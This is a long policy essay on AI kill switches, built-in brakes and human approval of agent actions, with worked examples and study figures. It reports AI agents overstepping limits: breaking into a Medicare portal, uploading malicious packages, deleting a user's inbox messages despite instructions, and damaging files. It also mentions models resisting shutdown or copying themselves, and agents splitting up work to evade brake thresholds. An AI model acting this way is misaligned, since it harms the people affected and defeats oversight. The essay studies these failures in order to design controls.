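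Supporters of the amendment had made a narrower claim than the one the government rejected. Clement-Jones called the power a "vital safety net" for stopping a runaway system before it could damage critical infrastructure, according to ITPro's *An AI kill switch ‘only solves half the problem’ with national security*. He argued that ministers had no clear legal power to order an emergency shutdown. Andrea Miotti of ControlAI, a campaign group that backed Sobel's version, had in mind attackers misusing British data centres and dangerous systems being developed in Britain. He said in Computer Weekly's *MPs propose ‘kill switch’ to shut down rogue AI systems* that a country unable to shut down AI systems on its own soil was not truly sovereign over AI.

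The government is right that a British switch would not stop a model in California or a downloaded copy in another country, but that is a poor reason for having no switch in Britain. Fire brigades are useful even though they cannot put out fires abroad. A better argument against the amendment is that closing a data centre would also disrupt the hospitals and banks it serves. The amendment partly addresses this by requiring exercises and a high threshold, but it does not require a way to isolate one AI system from everything else in the building.

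A week before the rejection, *UK providers face wider reporting under cyber bill* (Howse, 2026) reported that ministers were exploring powers to restrict access to AI systems that pose serious national security risks. In October, ministers who had doubted that Britain could switch off foreign AI sought the right to examine it, through the clause on foreign suppliers. Smith says the clause would let the government inspect AI companies anywhere, require them to test their models, and impose sanctions if they refused. Telecompaper's *UK govt moves to enhance protections against AI cyber threats* describes what is apparently the same amendment more mildly, as a way to learn how AI incidents happen and prevent repeats, with the details to follow in later regulations.

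### What four months are worth

Even a perfectly enforced ban on a hosted model loses much of its value once people can download something equally capable. The estimate by Casper and colleagues in the first section put open-weight models 3 to 12 months behind the frontier. Suppose the lag is four months, towards the short end, and that a state refuses to let a new hosted model into the country:

time gained = lag − time taken to decide

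If the state decides on the day of release, it gains four months. If it spends a month examining the model while people are already using it, it gains three. With a lag of 12 months and the same one-month examination, it would gain 11.

These are upper limits, because the refusal only stops people within the country who cannot get around it. Suppose those people would cause a quarter of the harm that misuse of the model does there, and people abroad would cause the rest. Over four months, the refusal would then prevent as much harm as the model would otherwise do in one month. If the developer's home state withheld the model everywhere, and the lag stayed the same, the gain would be the full four months. Refusing to admit the model gains nothing against an agent like the one in the Medicare case, which the developer itself was running in another country.

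A country that keeps out AI tools that can find software weaknesses also keeps them from the people who repair its websites, while attackers abroad go on using them. Smith points to a weakness in the programming language PHP that somebody found with OpenAI's tools in October 2026. Experts think about 70% of websites use PHP. When the four months are over, the open-weight model that arrives may be harder to control than the one the state refused, because customers can run it without a host that could cut them off.

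A refusal is worth having when much of the danger comes from users at home, and when defenders can get access before everyone else and have a job they can finish during the delay. Services Australia confirmed one weakness and closed one portal in under six days. In four months a government could check and repair many public websites, especially if the developer told it where to look, but it could hardly write a law. The British cyber bill has been in development for more than five years (Martin, 2026, *British government ‘complacent’ on cyber threats from hostile states, peers warn*), and Australia plans its AI safety legislation for 2027. Refusing one model after another doesn't lengthen the delay, because the state's users stay about four months behind for as long as the refusals continue.

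### Unequal control

Kenya, Australia and Britain have little control partly because AI developers and their suppliers are mostly based elsewhere. Most developers of frontier models are in the United States and China. American companies run the largest cloud services and design most of the chips, which factories in Taiwan make with Dutch machines. Those governments can claim jurisdiction by territory and nationality, and the things they would need to seize or switch off are close at hand. In June 2026, the US government showed how far this power can extend when it issued an order on the models of Anthropic, another American developer.

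Smith notes that Britain has no developer of general-purpose models of its own and depends on American and Chinese ones. Mark Boost, who runs the British cloud company Civo, told ITPro that this dependence already gives foreign governments and companies a kill switch over British infrastructure. Boost has a commercial interest in saying this, but his customers seem to share the worry. In a survey by Proton, which also sells alternatives to American services, 74% of respondents were concerned about losing access to services. Britain's AI Security Institute similarly depends on foreign companies for information. LBC relays a Financial Times report that Anthropic withheld a new model, Claude Mythos 5.1, from the institute and gave it only to vetted American organisations.

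States without frontier developers still have leverage through their markets, their data centres and the companies' concern for their reputations. OpenAI sent Kwon, one of its most senior executives, to Sydney to apologise even though Australia had imposed no penalty on the company. Kwon told the hearing that OpenAI now monitored its models in real time during training, with an alarm for unintended contact with the internet, and that this had allowed it to warn New South Wales of another hack within 48 hours. Political pressure alone achieved this large improvement on 83 days. But Sam Altman, the head of OpenAI, declined to appear, as The Straits Times reports in *OpenAI contrite at Australian inquiry on breaches but avoids full public glare* (2026). Until Australia passes a reporting law, the company can decide how long to keep its new promises.

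## The argument for building the brake into the system

No Australian could have stopped the agent that broke into the Medicare portal. Supporters of built-in brakes want developers to install a stopping mechanism in a system before anyone uses it, so that people in Sydney or Nairobi have some protection without first winning a dispute over jurisdiction.

### Five premises

The case for making such brakes compulsory runs roughly as follows:

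1. Some AI actions cause serious harm faster than any authority can respond.
2. The harm may fall in a state with no power over the developer.
3. A brake placed at the source works wherever people use the system.
4. Competition wears down the voluntary use of brakes.
5. Whoever builds a dangerous system should have to show that they can control it.

Therefore, the law should require makers to build brakes in.

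The fifth premise is a moral claim that supporters often leave unstated. Without it, the other four show only that brakes would be useful, not who should have to provide them.

Advocates usually defend only part of this argument. Hall reports in *What even is an AI kill switch?* that Jack Clark, a co-founder of Anthropic, raised the idea of mandatory kill switches in September 2026. Congressman Ted Lieu's *REPS LIEU AND MORAN INTRODUCE BILL TO REQUIRE KILL SWITCH* (2026) announces a bill that would require American developers to keep the ability to throttle, suspend or shut down their most powerful systems. Malo Bourgon, who heads the Machine Intelligence Research Institute, told Canadian parliamentarians that "we need to be able to build in the capability" to stop frontier development, according to the transcript on openparliament.ca. His "off-switch" includes the laws and institutions that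 governments would need to restrict AI, so it is much broader than a feature of one product. He also stressed that building it would not commit anyone to using it.

### Speed and distance

The attack on Hugging Face involved thousands of actions at machine speed, as allAfrica's *The World Needs a 'Global Ai Cop' Before It Is Too Late* points out, and the Medicare break-in took about an hour. Washington Examiner's *An 'AI kill switch' won't stop doomsday. It will cause it* (2026) objects that "good science fiction makes for bad policy". Its example, an AI that disables air traffic control while planes are in the air, is fiction, but the attack on Hugging Face was real.

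A brake prevents harm only if

time to notice + time to decide + time to stop < time until the harm

In the Medicare case, OpenAI may have needed 54 days just to notice. Experts advising California's governor, Gavin Newsom, proposed in November 2026 that developers report critical incidents within 48 hours, down from 15 days. Al Bayan's *كاليفورنيا تتحرك لانتزاع زر إيقاف الذكاء الاصطناعي من الشركات* adds that the limit would be 24 hours for imminent catastrophic risks. Even 24 hours is far too slow for an attack that is over in an hour, so the first premise gives little support to a switch that a minister has to order. It supports a brake that stops the system automatically and leaves a person to decide whether the system may start again.

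The ThoughtSpot executive writing in TechRadar argues that no emergency shutdown power would have prevented two other incidents this year. In one, Anthropic's models reached real systems because a misconfiguration had left their test environments connected to the internet. In the other, researchers blamed a swarm of OpenAI agents for uploading more than 2,000 malicious packages to RubyGems, a public code library. He is probably right about shutdown orders, but an automatic brake that cut the connection at the first contact with an outside address might have helped if the engineers who misconfigured the test had configured the brake correctly.

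Many harms are slower. Hiring software that discriminates does its damage over months or years, which gives a regulator time to act. The premise therefore covers only systems that can do a lot of harm quickly.

The second premise holds in the Medicare case, and Mail & Guardian's *The case for United Nations leadership on AI* (2026) applies it to Africa, where most countries use frontier models without producing any, yet may bear a disproportionate share of the risk from fraud and cyberattacks. A built-in brake would protect these countries without giving them a say in how it works. If a developer tests its triggers mainly on American banks and English-language fraud, the brake might never trip for fraud in Kenya's mobile payments.

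### What a brake at the source can reach

For a hosted model, the third premise is largely true. In June 2026 the US Commerce Department ordered Anthropic to cut off all foreign nationals from its two newest models. Small Wars Journal's *America's AI Kill Switch Has No Rules* (2026), which summarises an article by the legal scholar Alan Rozenshtein, reports that the order in effect shut the models down worldwide because the company could not verify its users' nationality at that scale. Michael Vermeer, a scientist at the research organisation RAND Corporation, told Hall that a local cutoff, in which "you literally unplug a cable", is probably technically trivial.

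The premise fails once a model's weights are published. Anyone who runs a copy can delete a stop command from the software around the model and retrain the model to drop the refusals its developer trained into it. The California report itself acknowledges that models already running on independent servers are hard to disable, as Al Bayan notes. An open-weight developer's last reliable brake is the decision whether to publish. Thieves who copy a hosted model's weights can remove its brakes in the same way.

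Gulf News' *AI's kill switch* points out that even a hosted brake may not cancel a payment instruction that an agent has already sent, so somebody has to find out whether the payment is pending or complete. The article also cites August guidance from Britain's National Cyber Security Centre that emergency controls may have to restrict network access and cut the links between agents and the machines running their models.

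### Competition and the burden of proof

A company that stops its own system pays for the interruption, while most of the benefit may go to strangers. Vermeer told Hall that "the incentives are just not aligned to use a kill switch", even where one is trivial to build. Customers who lose money to a faulty agent will demand a better one, but the Medicare break-in cost OpenAI's customers nothing.

When Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, called in September for slower progress at the frontier, Elon Musk and Sam Altman quickly backed him. Their support fits the fourth premise rather well, though it might look like evidence against it, because a company that would never slow down alone has every reason to support a slowdown by everyone. Commercial pressure also affects the people who check the companies. Rif Saurous, who works at the auditing non-profit METR, told a California Senate hearing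 that auditors are "under soft pressure to maintain good relationships" with AI developers, as Jefferson Public Radio's *Newsom touts an AI kill switch to halt dangerous OpenAI, Anthropic releases* (2026) reports.

If competition discourages a company from using a brake it installed voluntarily, it will also discourage the company from using one that the law required it to install. So a law that only requires companies to install brakes is too weak. Either the brake must trip automatically or someone outside the company must be able to order its use. The California panel recommends the second option. Large developers would have to demonstrate that they can shut their models down, and the state could order a shutdown if they refused.

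Kyler (2026), in *Humanity must adopt safeguards on AI before it gets out of control*, defends the fifth premise with the precautionary principle. He quotes a 1998 declaration from a conference at Wingspread, which puts the burden of proof on whoever proposes an activity and not on the public. The case for brakes requires the maker to prove only that it can stop the system, which a test can show for a hosted model. A strict reading of the principle would require much more, and could keep almost any general-purpose system off the market, since nobody can prove that one is safe in every use.

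The argument leaves open who should impose the requirement. California is unusually well placed to do so because OpenAI and Anthropic are based there. *The International Community's Need for Human Oversight in Artificial Intelligence*, written before the EU adopted its AI Act, proposes a treaty modelled on Article 14 of the draft, including the stop button. The treaty would cover only employment, education, and law enforcement and criminal justice, so an agent researching medical spending would have fallen outside it.

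### Objections and replies

Critics of AI regulation often object that people cannot oversee a machine that exceeds their own abilities. According to In Principle, the EU's answer is partly a choice of values, that people should have the final say over how such systems are used. Overseers may also use other machines to help them, as long as they still understand what is happening. A more practical reply is that stopping something takes less skill than doing it. A railway passenger who sees smoke can pull the emergency cord without knowing how to drive the train. Digi.no's *Menneskelig kontroll av KI*, a Norwegian opinion piece, is sceptical of constant human approval and therefore recommends technical "emergency brakes" that hand control to a person once risk passes a threshold. The objection is much stronger for restarting, because somebody then has to judge whether the fault is gone, and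 a person who cannot tell will be under pressure to approve the restart.

Another worry is that a brake gives its holder power over everyone who depends on the system. In Rozenshtein's view, the June order showed that the American government has enormous power over frontier AI but no coherent legal standard for using it. Governments may also have motives other than safety. The Pentagon tried to blacklist Anthropic under a procurement law historically reserved for foreign adversaries, and a federal judge found this was probably unlawful retaliation for protected speech, according to TechRound's *Should Governments Have The Power To Switch Off The World's Most Powerful*. Criminals might also want the switch. A 2024 proposal for chips that a regulator could disable remotely itself warned of the risks of getting it wrong, according to Slashdot.

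But much of this power already exists. The Commerce Department used export control law against Anthropic without any kill switch statute. A good statute could limit what officials may do. Under the California proposal, described in UA.News' *California proposes emergency shutdowns of dangerous AI models*, officials would need compelling evidence of an imminent catastrophe or a serious risk of losing control. They would have to choose the least restrictive measure that removes the threat and lift the order when the danger has passed. The order would take effect at once, but the developer could challenge it in court. These limits are sensible, but they protect the developer more than they protect users abroad, such as a clinic in Lagos that loses its software overnight.

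A legal minimum can also become the most that companies do. A developer that has passed the official test has little commercial reason to build a better brake, and it can point to the certificate when something goes wrong. Newsom wants Congress to treat California's framework "as a floor, not a ceiling", according to Newsroom America's *Newsom's AI Safety Recommendations Draw Backing as Becerra Pledges January Action* (2026), but that concerns lawmakers and would not by itself make a company exceed the minimum. Regulating results, such as how many seconds the service takes to stop, would help, as would tightening the requirement as technology improves. If the fourth premise is right, the alternative to a fixed minimum is a voluntary standard that weakens over time.

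Delay costs money, and where doctors rely on a system, people may die. Suppose a brake on a payment service trips by mistake six times a year and each halt costs customers $1 million. If the brake also prevents one $500 million disaster every 50 years, it saves an average of $10 million a year at a cost of $6 million. With 12 false alarms a year, it would cost more than it saves. McClune (2026), in *Under the EU AI Act, the human in the loop*, is more optimistic and thinks oversight "should cost a little up front and save us a great deal after". Whether it does depends on the number of false alarms and how much each one stops.

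Having a brake is also less disruptive than using it. LawAI, a research institute, argues that some policies would make AI meaningfully safer without significantly hindering innovation. Keeping a tested ability to stop a hosted model seems a good candidate. Holding back a useful medical model for six months would be more disruptive, and a supporter of built-in brakes need not endorse it.

### Trains and stock exchanges

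Engineers and regulators have built automatic brakes before. On many trains, the driver must keep pressing a pedal or holding a handle, and the train brakes if they let go. This dead-man's device works without diagnosing what has gone wrong, because the absence of the driver's signal triggers it. Once the train has stopped, the driver can reset the device and continue. If the driver is ill, the railway must send someone.

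Mark Nitzberg, who directs the Center for Human-Compatible AI at the University of California, Berkeley, told Hall about a similar device for data-centre chips, which would stop the chips if a regular message failed to arrive: "Every minute, some message must come in." But a train has one driver, while a frontier model may have millions of users, and a network fault lasting just over a minute could cut off all of them. Stopping is also nearly always the safe choice for a train with no conscious driver, but an AI agent that stops halfway through moving a company's customer records may leave them in a worse state than if it had finished.

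Even this simple device can fail. In 2003 a train driver had a heart attack near Waterfall, south of Sydney, and the train derailed at high speed, killing him and six passengers. The train had a dead-man's pedal, but an official inquiry concluded that the weight of his legs had probably held it down.

Stock exchanges stop trading when prices fall too fast. In the United States, trading halts for 15 minutes if the S&P 500 share index falls 7% from the previous day's close, and again if it falls 13%, though neither halt applies late in the afternoon. A 20% fall ends trading for the day. Nobody has to decide whether the market is in a panic or when the panic is over, because trading stops at set thresholds and resumes on a timetable. The pause gives traders time to think. But an AI system with a dangerous fault would be just as dangerous after 15 minutes, so its brake should hold until a person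 releases it.

Exchanges can also base a halt on a single public number, a stock index, while AI regulators have no comparable measure of whether an agent is getting out of hand. And American exchanges all halt together, whereas a developer that stops its model may lose customers to a rival within minutes. A badly chosen trigger can also make things worse. In January 2016 China introduced a rule that paused trading when the market fell 5% and closed it for the day at 7%. The rule ended trading early on two of the first four trading days, and the regulator suspended it that week. Many analysts thought that investors had rushed to sell before the next halt. Similarly, if a developer's agents stop after a fixed number of risky actions, users or the agents themselves might split up the work to stay below the limit.

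### What a built-in brake needs

A brake needs a trigger that people have defined in advance and a machine can detect, such as contact with an address outside the test or a payment above a set amount. Klaassen and Frazier (2026) complain in *Who, If Anyone, Should Have a License to Kill AI?* that proposals for kill switches leave it unclear who activates the switch, what it shuts off and when that is justified. "Compelling evidence" of a catastrophe is a reasonable standard for an official whose order a court can review, but software cannot apply it.

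It also needs a safe default for when the signal fails or nobody answers. That default will not always be a full shutdown. A payment agent could stop sending money but keep a list of unfinished transfers, and a hospital system could keep showing records without changing them. The preamble to the EU AI Act calls for built-in constraints that a system cannot override, but only "where appropriate". A dead-man's device prevents a system from running unsupervised, but as In Principle points out, the Act does not expressly require systems to be designed that way.

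Someone must then be responsible for deciding whether the system restarts. That person should be able to pass the five-question test of control and should not lose pay because the service is down. Under the California proposal, the developer acts first, and the state steps in only if the developer cannot or will not act. If the brake is to work across borders, foreign authorities also need to know whom to contact. OpenAI sent its warning about Medicare to an inbox for tips from the public. An Australian official trying to stop an agent in San Francisco should not have to rely on a similar inbox.

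Finally, the maker has to prove that the brake works. According to Al Bayan, the California report recommends regular tests by independent bodies, including tests of whether a model can resist shutdown or copy parts of itself to other servers. The panel also suggests that the state consider assigning auditors to companies instead of letting companies choose their own. Some of these tests should be unannounced and use the live service, because models increasingly recognise when they are being tested. Testers should measure how long the last agent in the last region takes to stop, and check which of its instructions other systems are still carrying out. Before a developer publishes a model's weights, testers would have to give a copy to someone determined to remove the brake.

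## Human approval of an agent's actions

The simplest built-in brake makes an agent wait before an action until a person approves or rejects it. The person can prevent harm before it happens, with less disruption than a shutdown, since the agent's other work can continue. But this relies on the attention of one person, who may have to review hundreds of actions a day.

### One payment, step by step

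A bookkeeper in Nairobi tells her AI agent to pay this week's invoices. One of them, for €18,000, comes from a supplier in Rotterdam and gives a new account number. The agent reads the invoice and writes a transfer request with an amount, an account and a date. No money moves unless other software passes the request to the bank.

The brake belongs in software outside the model, which can refuse any request that lacks an approval. An instruction to a model works only if the model follows it. *Do User-Authored Permission Policies Improve Protection Against AI Agent Overreach?* (Yan, 2026) describes a safety researcher whose agent began deleting messages from her inbox even though she had told it to confirm before acting.

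First, the software sorts the request. *A Two-Dimensional Framework for AI Agent Design Patterns* (2026) describes one way to do this, in which the software applies rules that forbid certain actions outright, then rules that let low-risk actions pass, and sends whatever remains to a person. The rules classify actions by how much damage a mistake would do and whether anyone could undo it. A small payment to the firm's usual stationer would pass. The software holds the Rotterdam transfer because it is large, the account is new, and money that has reached a foreign bank is hard to get back. Meanwhile, the agent continues with the other invoices.

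The bookkeeper then has to see what she is approving. *The Hitchhiker's Guide to Agentic AI* (2026) recommends a summary in plain language, a signal showing whether the action can be undone, and the agent's reasons and earlier steps. For this transfer she would also want the invoice, with the supplier's old and new account numbers side by side. But according to *Reframing LLM Agent Security as an Agent-Human Interaction Problem* (2026), the typical prompt shows only a raw command on a single line, and some prompts ask whether to allow an action without giving any context.

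The bookkeeper can approve the transfer, change it or refuse it. Salerno, Gao and colleagues (2026), in *Let the Agent Do It?*, interviewed 18 software practitioners and surveyed 115 about such decisions. They argue that an interface should let people specify whether they are refusing one action or ruling out a whole approach. If the bookkeeper refuses only this transfer, the agent may sensibly try to pay the same invoice by card. If she doubts the invoice itself, she needs a way to tell the agent not to pay it by any method.

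Finally, the software logs the decision. An investigator who has only a name and a time learns only who clicked and when, so a useful record also includes what the screen showed, how long the approver took and how many requests she had already handled that day.

### What to hold, and what silence means

A rule based only on the amount would let through a €50 payment to a fraudster, as well as actions that cost nothing but nobody can undo, such as reading private messages. Sorting by consequence is better, but it also produces errors. Yan built a sorter from a language model and simulated a user who had forbidden one kind of action. The sorter failed to stop 14% of the forbidden tools and wrongly stopped 4% of the others. Sending doubtful cases to the user cut misses to 11% but raised unnecessary interruptions to 7%.

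Designers also have to decide what an agent should do when nobody answers its request for approval. *The Hitchhiker's Guide to Agentic AI* recommends that the agent pause. If silence counted as consent, the agent could act without review when a request arrived during the bookkeeper's lunch. Requests go unanswered more often when work crosses borders, because 10 a.m. in Nairobi is around midnight in San Francisco.

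Waiting for approval can also do harm. The supplier in Rotterdam may charge for late payment, and a delay in paying wages hurts people who had no part in the decision. Passing an unanswered request to a second person after an hour would deal with most such cases. For a few actions, such as freezing a stolen card, waiting is more dangerous than acting, so the software should act first and ask afterwards.

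The Rotterdam transfer might also need two approvals. Many firms already have one employee prepare a payment and another release it, which makes it harder for a single tired or dishonest person to send the money. But each may assume the other has checked the account number. The software can reduce this risk by hiding the first person's decision until the second has made hers.

### Why reviewers miss errors

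Automation bias affects even experts. The European Union's data protection supervisor describes a 2023 experiment, published in *Radiology*, in which 27 radiologists read 50 mammograms, each with a rating suggested by AI. When the suggestion was correct, radiologists at every level of experience gave the right rating about 80% of the time. When it was wrong, the least experienced were right about 20% of the time and the most experienced about 46%.

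Finished work from an agent can be just as persuasive. In *Looks Fine to Me*, Dissanayake, Weerasinghe and colleagues (2026) asked 36 people who knew Python to complete six tasks with a coding agent. The agent's code was correct in some tasks, failed a visible check in some, and in others passed every visible check despite containing an error. Although participants learned beforehand that the checks covered only basic functions, they found and fixed only 28 of the 71 hidden errors (39%).

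In 34 of the 43 misses, the participant rated their confidence at 4 or 5 out of 5. Beginners fixed 17% of the hidden errors and advanced programmers fixed 57%, though the groups had only six and seven people. Experience with AI agents made no measurable difference. The participants also wore smart glasses that tracked their gaze and a watch that measured their heart rate. Neither measure reliably predicted who would miss an error, so a company probably cannot solve the problem by monitoring its reviewers this way.

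These participants had a handful of tasks and plenty of time. An approver usually has a queue.

### Approval fatigue

People who answer many prompts stop reading them. The largest published test of this approval fatigue comes from Anthropic, which sells an alternative to prompts. *Auto mode is now the default in Claude Code* (2026) reports that users of Claude Code, Anthropic's agent for writing software, approve 97% of requests for permission. That figure is weak evidence of fatigue by itself, because a perfect reviewer would approve 99% of commands if 99% were harmless. Users reject 39% of the plans that Claude Code presents before starting work, which is more informative because it suggests that they do read some of what they approve.

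Anthropic also paid for an experiment with 1,053 professional testers. Partway through each session, the text of one prompt changed to a clearly dangerous command, although nothing dangerous would run if the tester approved it. Only 143 testers, or 13.6%, refused the command. Testers caught about 17% of the dangerous commands early in a session and about 5% after 50 or more prompts. Anthropic's automated check, which uses a model to review each action, blocked 89% of the same commands.

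The company used these results to justify making the automated check the default. The testers also worked in an artificial environment where they had nothing of their own to lose, and a bookkeeper with her employer's money at stake may check more carefully.

The people in Yan's study did better. Its 113 participants, from outside the software industry, supervised an agent through a simulated day of 18 actions. Seven of the actions went beyond what the user had asked for, such as buying an airport lounge pass or reading bank transactions. Participants who had to approve every action blocked 59.6% of those seven. They spent 142 seconds on all 18 decisions, about eight seconds each. But they had only 18 prompts to answer, all in plain language, and some of the seven actions were nearly harmless, such as telephoning the airport, which most people allowed. The two studies differ too much to plot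 a curve from 60% down to 5%, but both results fit the idea that people review a short, clear list much better than a long, technical one.

Some people turn the prompts off. *Don't Let AI Agents YOLO Your Files* (2026) finds that a failure of user review contributed to 105 of 290 reports of agents damaging users' files. In 80 of the reports, the user had set the agent to run without asking. In 31, the prompt showed a command but not what it would do to the files. According to The Decoder's *AI agents are thriving in software development but barely exist anywhere else*, an earlier Anthropic study found that new users of Claude Code let every action through in about 20% of their sessions, and that this share rose as they gained experience. By August 2026, a quarter of interactive sessions began with the prompts switched off.

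### Reviewing code at the speed of AI

The best long-term evidence on human review under pressure comes from software companies. Programmers submit a change to shared code as a "pull request", which a colleague can examine before it takes effect. *AI Writes Faster Than Humans Can Review* (He, Agarwal and colleagues, 2026) followed 802 developers and 196,212 pull requests at one company from January 2024 to April 2026. In June 2025, the company's chief technology officer set a goal of doubling each engineer's output with AI.

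The company roughly reached that goal ten months later. Pull requests had grown to 3.1 times their early-2025 number and human reviewers to only 1.5 times theirs, so each reviewer had about twice as many to read. The share of pull requests that any human reviewed fell from 89% to 68%, and the share that received a written comment from a human fell from 39% to 21%. The share that humans approved without comment stayed at about half. The share that AI reviewed rose from 19% to 84%.

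Yet the share of changes that the company later reversed did not rise. This gives some support to the suspicion that much human review was a formality all along. He and his colleagues are more cautious, because the reversal rate does not capture many defects, or problems that appear only when someone has to maintain the code. Reversing bad code also repairs much of the damage, but nobody can simply reverse a transfer of €18,000 once it has left a bank in Rotterdam.

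Evidence from elsewhere is mixed. *Comprehension Audits to Mitigate Risks from Automated AI Research* (2026) covers 224 organisations. Humans reviewed about 80% of pull requests without signs of AI, and the rate was typically about 8 percentage points lower for those with them. That gap disappears when the analysis weights by contributor. The drop was larger among people running fleets of agents. Humans reviewed about half of the pull requests from this group in early 2024 but less than 30% later, or about 40% counting only projects active throughout.

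*On Autopilot?* (2026) finds that, in open-source projects, most pull requests that people write with AI close without explicit review. But *How Do AI Coding Agents Contribute to Software Development?* (2026) reports that pull requests from four of the five agents it studies draw more comments than those written by humans. People seem able to review an agent's work properly but struggle when one person submits work from many agents.

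*Level Up! AI-Driven Challenges and Adaptations to Code Review Practices* (2026) found that 79% of developers used AI to understand pull requests or guide their review, but the results did not support the idea that this removes the problem of volume.

### How much gets through

A harmful action can get past an approval point in two ways. The sorting rule may let it pass, or the reviewer may approve it. If the rule holds a share *c* of all harmful actions and reviewers catch a share *d* of those, then

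share that gets through = 1 − *cd*

The table compares four ways of reviewing agents' actions at a hypothetical payment company whose agents carry out 2,000 a day, 20 of them harmful. The values of *c* are invented. For *d*, the first row is based on the assumption that people do better with a short list and five minutes for each case. The second and fourth rows use roughly the result from Yan's participants, and the third uses the result from Anthropic's testers.

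| What the rule holds | Actions held | Time for each | Reviewing hours | *c* | *d* | Share through | Harmful actions through |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| The gravest 40 | 40 | 5 minutes | 3.3 | 0.5 | 0.8 | 60% | 12 |
| The riskiest tenth | 200 | 2 minutes | 6.7 | 0.8 | 0.6 | 52% | 10.4 |
| Everything, one reviewer | 2,000 | 12 seconds | 6.7 | 1 | 0.136 | 86.4% | 17.3 |
| Everything, ten reviewers | 2,000 | 2 minutes | 66.7 | 1 | 0.6 | 40% | 8 |

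The second and third rows take the same 6.7 hours of review, but holding every action lets through about seven more harmful actions a day than holding only the riskiest tenth. With *c* at 1, reviewers who check every action would have to catch at least 48% of the harmful ones to do as well as they do with the riskiest tenth, which seems unlikely at 12 seconds per action.

Hiring ten reviewers helps, but the last row is probably too optimistic. Under the second rule, 16 of the 200 held actions are harmful, or about one in 12, compared with one in 100 when the software holds everything. Experiments modelled on airport baggage screening have shown that people miss a larger share of targets when the targets are rare. So holding more actions can lower *d* even if the reviewers don't have to hurry.

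If only the gravest 40 actions are held, reviewers would have to catch 96% of the harmful ones to match the second row. But the formula counts a wrong payment as one harmful action whether it is €50 or €500,000. Holding only these 40 actions may save the most money if they include all the largest payments.

Under the formula, the earlier choices also affect how many harmful actions get through. If a fifth of the requests in the second row expire before anyone reads them, and unanswered requests are approved by default, *d* falls from 0.6 to 0.48 and about 12 harmful actions get through. If two people must both approve each request, and each independently catches 60% of harmful actions, together they catch 84%. That lets 6.6 through but takes twice as many hours of review.

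Real reviewers are not independent, because when one misses an error, the next is likely to miss it too. Anthropic's experiment gives a rough measure of this. The testers caught only six (5%) of the 116 dangerous commands that the automated check missed, compared with 13.6% of all the dangerous commands. Adding the testers to the automated check would have raised the share caught from 89.0% to 89.6%.

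### Fewer prompts, planted errors and shorter shifts

Asking for approval less often to reduce fatigue can make people block fewer unauthorised actions. A third of Yan's participants wrote standing rules before the simulated day began, choosing "allow", "ask" or "never" for four kinds of action, such as spending money. This cut the average number of prompts from 18 to 10.9. It also lowered the share of unauthorised actions they blocked by about 20 percentage points, compared with people who decided on each action individually.

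Participants who wrote standing rules chose "ask" for 114 of their 140 rules, which put the decision off until the agent proposed an action. When the agent then asked about an unauthorised action, they approved it 67% of the time. Participants without standing rules, who were asked about every action, approved unauthorised ones 40% of the time, so fewer prompts did not make people more careful. Writing the rules may have made people feel they had already dealt with the risk, though the study cannot show this.

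What the prompts are about may matter more. The 39% rejection rate for plans in Claude Code suggests that people engage with a proposal they can understand as a whole, although users may reject plans because they are clumsy rather than dangerous. The bookkeeper could approve a list of the week's payments, with new accounts and unusual amounts at the top, and see a separate prompt only if the agent departs from the list.

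Software can also screen out routine requests. In May 2026, *Reframing LLM Agent Security as an Agent-Human Interaction Problem* found screening that adapts to risk only in academic work. Three months later, Anthropic made something similar the default for most of its subscribers. The company still advises people to review high-stakes changes to live systems themselves. That is sound advice, but people who have watched the software handle hundreds of requests without trouble are less prepared to judge the next one well.

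Anyone who relies on human approval should also measure how well it works. *Agent Reliability Profiles in Financial Services* (2026) recommends planting proposals that are wrong but harmless, and blocking any that a reviewer approves before they take effect. It also recommends recording how long reviewers take and how often they edit or reject a proposal. If approval is a formality, the agent has more autonomy than the company claims. Planted errors give a direct estimate of *d*. If the true value is about 0.6, a hundred planted errors will estimate it to within about ten percentage points, which takes 25 working days at four a day.

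Planted errors might also keep reviewers alert, but perhaps not for long. In an experiment by Dissanayake and colleagues, participants found 12 of 24 hidden errors when the task came straight after a visible failure, but only 1 of 11 when one correct task came in between. These numbers are small, and the second figure comes from only six people. If the effect is real, planting an error once a week would do little to keep reviewers alert, though it would still help measure how alert they are.

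Feedback looks more promising. After half the tasks, participants saw how well their solutions had done, and the share of hidden errors they fixed rose from 28% to 51%. Practice may explain some of that increase, and participants got no better at knowing when they had missed something.

Time limits can apply to the request, the approval or the reviewer's shift. A request can lapse if nobody answers it in time. An approval can expire when the details change, so the bookkeeper's consent from Monday no longer counts if the invoice changes on Tuesday. The fall from 17% to 5% in Anthropic's experiment supports limiting reviewers' shifts, though nobody in that study tested whether a break restores attention.

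The evidence for making people wait before they approve an action is weaker. Dissanayake and colleagues found that participants spent 10.8 minutes on tasks in which they resolved the hidden error and 5.8 minutes on the others, but some of the extra time must have gone into repairing the error. Reviewers may simply not pay attention during an enforced delay.

### Narrow permissions

Unlike these remedies, which all try to improve someone's attention, narrow permissions reduce the need for it by limiting what the agent can do. The Nairobi firm could let its agent pay only accounts on an approved list, up to a fixed amount, and let only the bookkeeper add accounts to the list. The agent then could not send €18,000 to the new account in Rotterdam, however convincing the invoice. The bookkeeper would have to add the account first, preferably after phoning the supplier on a number she already had.

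If such limits make a share *p* of the harmful actions impossible, the share that gets through falls to (1 − *p*)(1 − *cd*). With *p* at one half and the riskiest-tenth rule from the table, 26% of harmful actions get through, or about five a day. The limits also work at any hour and take up no reviewer time.

Narrow permissions need upkeep. Anthropic's *How we built Claude Code auto mode* describes the sandbox, a closed environment that an agent cannot reach outside, as safe but laborious because each new capability needs configuring. A payment agent with an out-of-date permission list will fail when a new supplier demands a deposit, and somebody will be tempted to widen its access permanently. Anthropic found that about half of active users of Claude Code's command-line version had written standing rules to let commands through, and many of the rules were broad enough to permit almost anything.

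Developers already combine such limits with other kinds of oversight. *Human oversight of agentic systems in practice* (Dhanorkar, 2026) found that they set constraints in advance, planned jointly with the agent, watched it live and reviewed its work afterwards. Some also took passing tests as a guarantee that the code was correct. The hidden errors in *Looks Fine to Me* exploited the same mistake.

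### Who answers for the click

If reviewers miss this much, laws that rely on them may do harm. In *The Flaws of Policies Requiring Human Oversight of Government Algorithms*, Green (2021) examined 41 policy documents, 23 of them actual or proposed legislation. They included the EU's data protection law, which restricts important decisions based solely on automated processing, and a Washington State law that permits some facial recognition if a human meaningfully reviews the most important decisions.

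Green found that the great majority of research shows people cannot reliably do the job these policies give them. He therefore argued that a human reviewer makes a faulty tool look acceptable, and that when the tool fails, the agency and the company that sold it can blame the employee who signed off.

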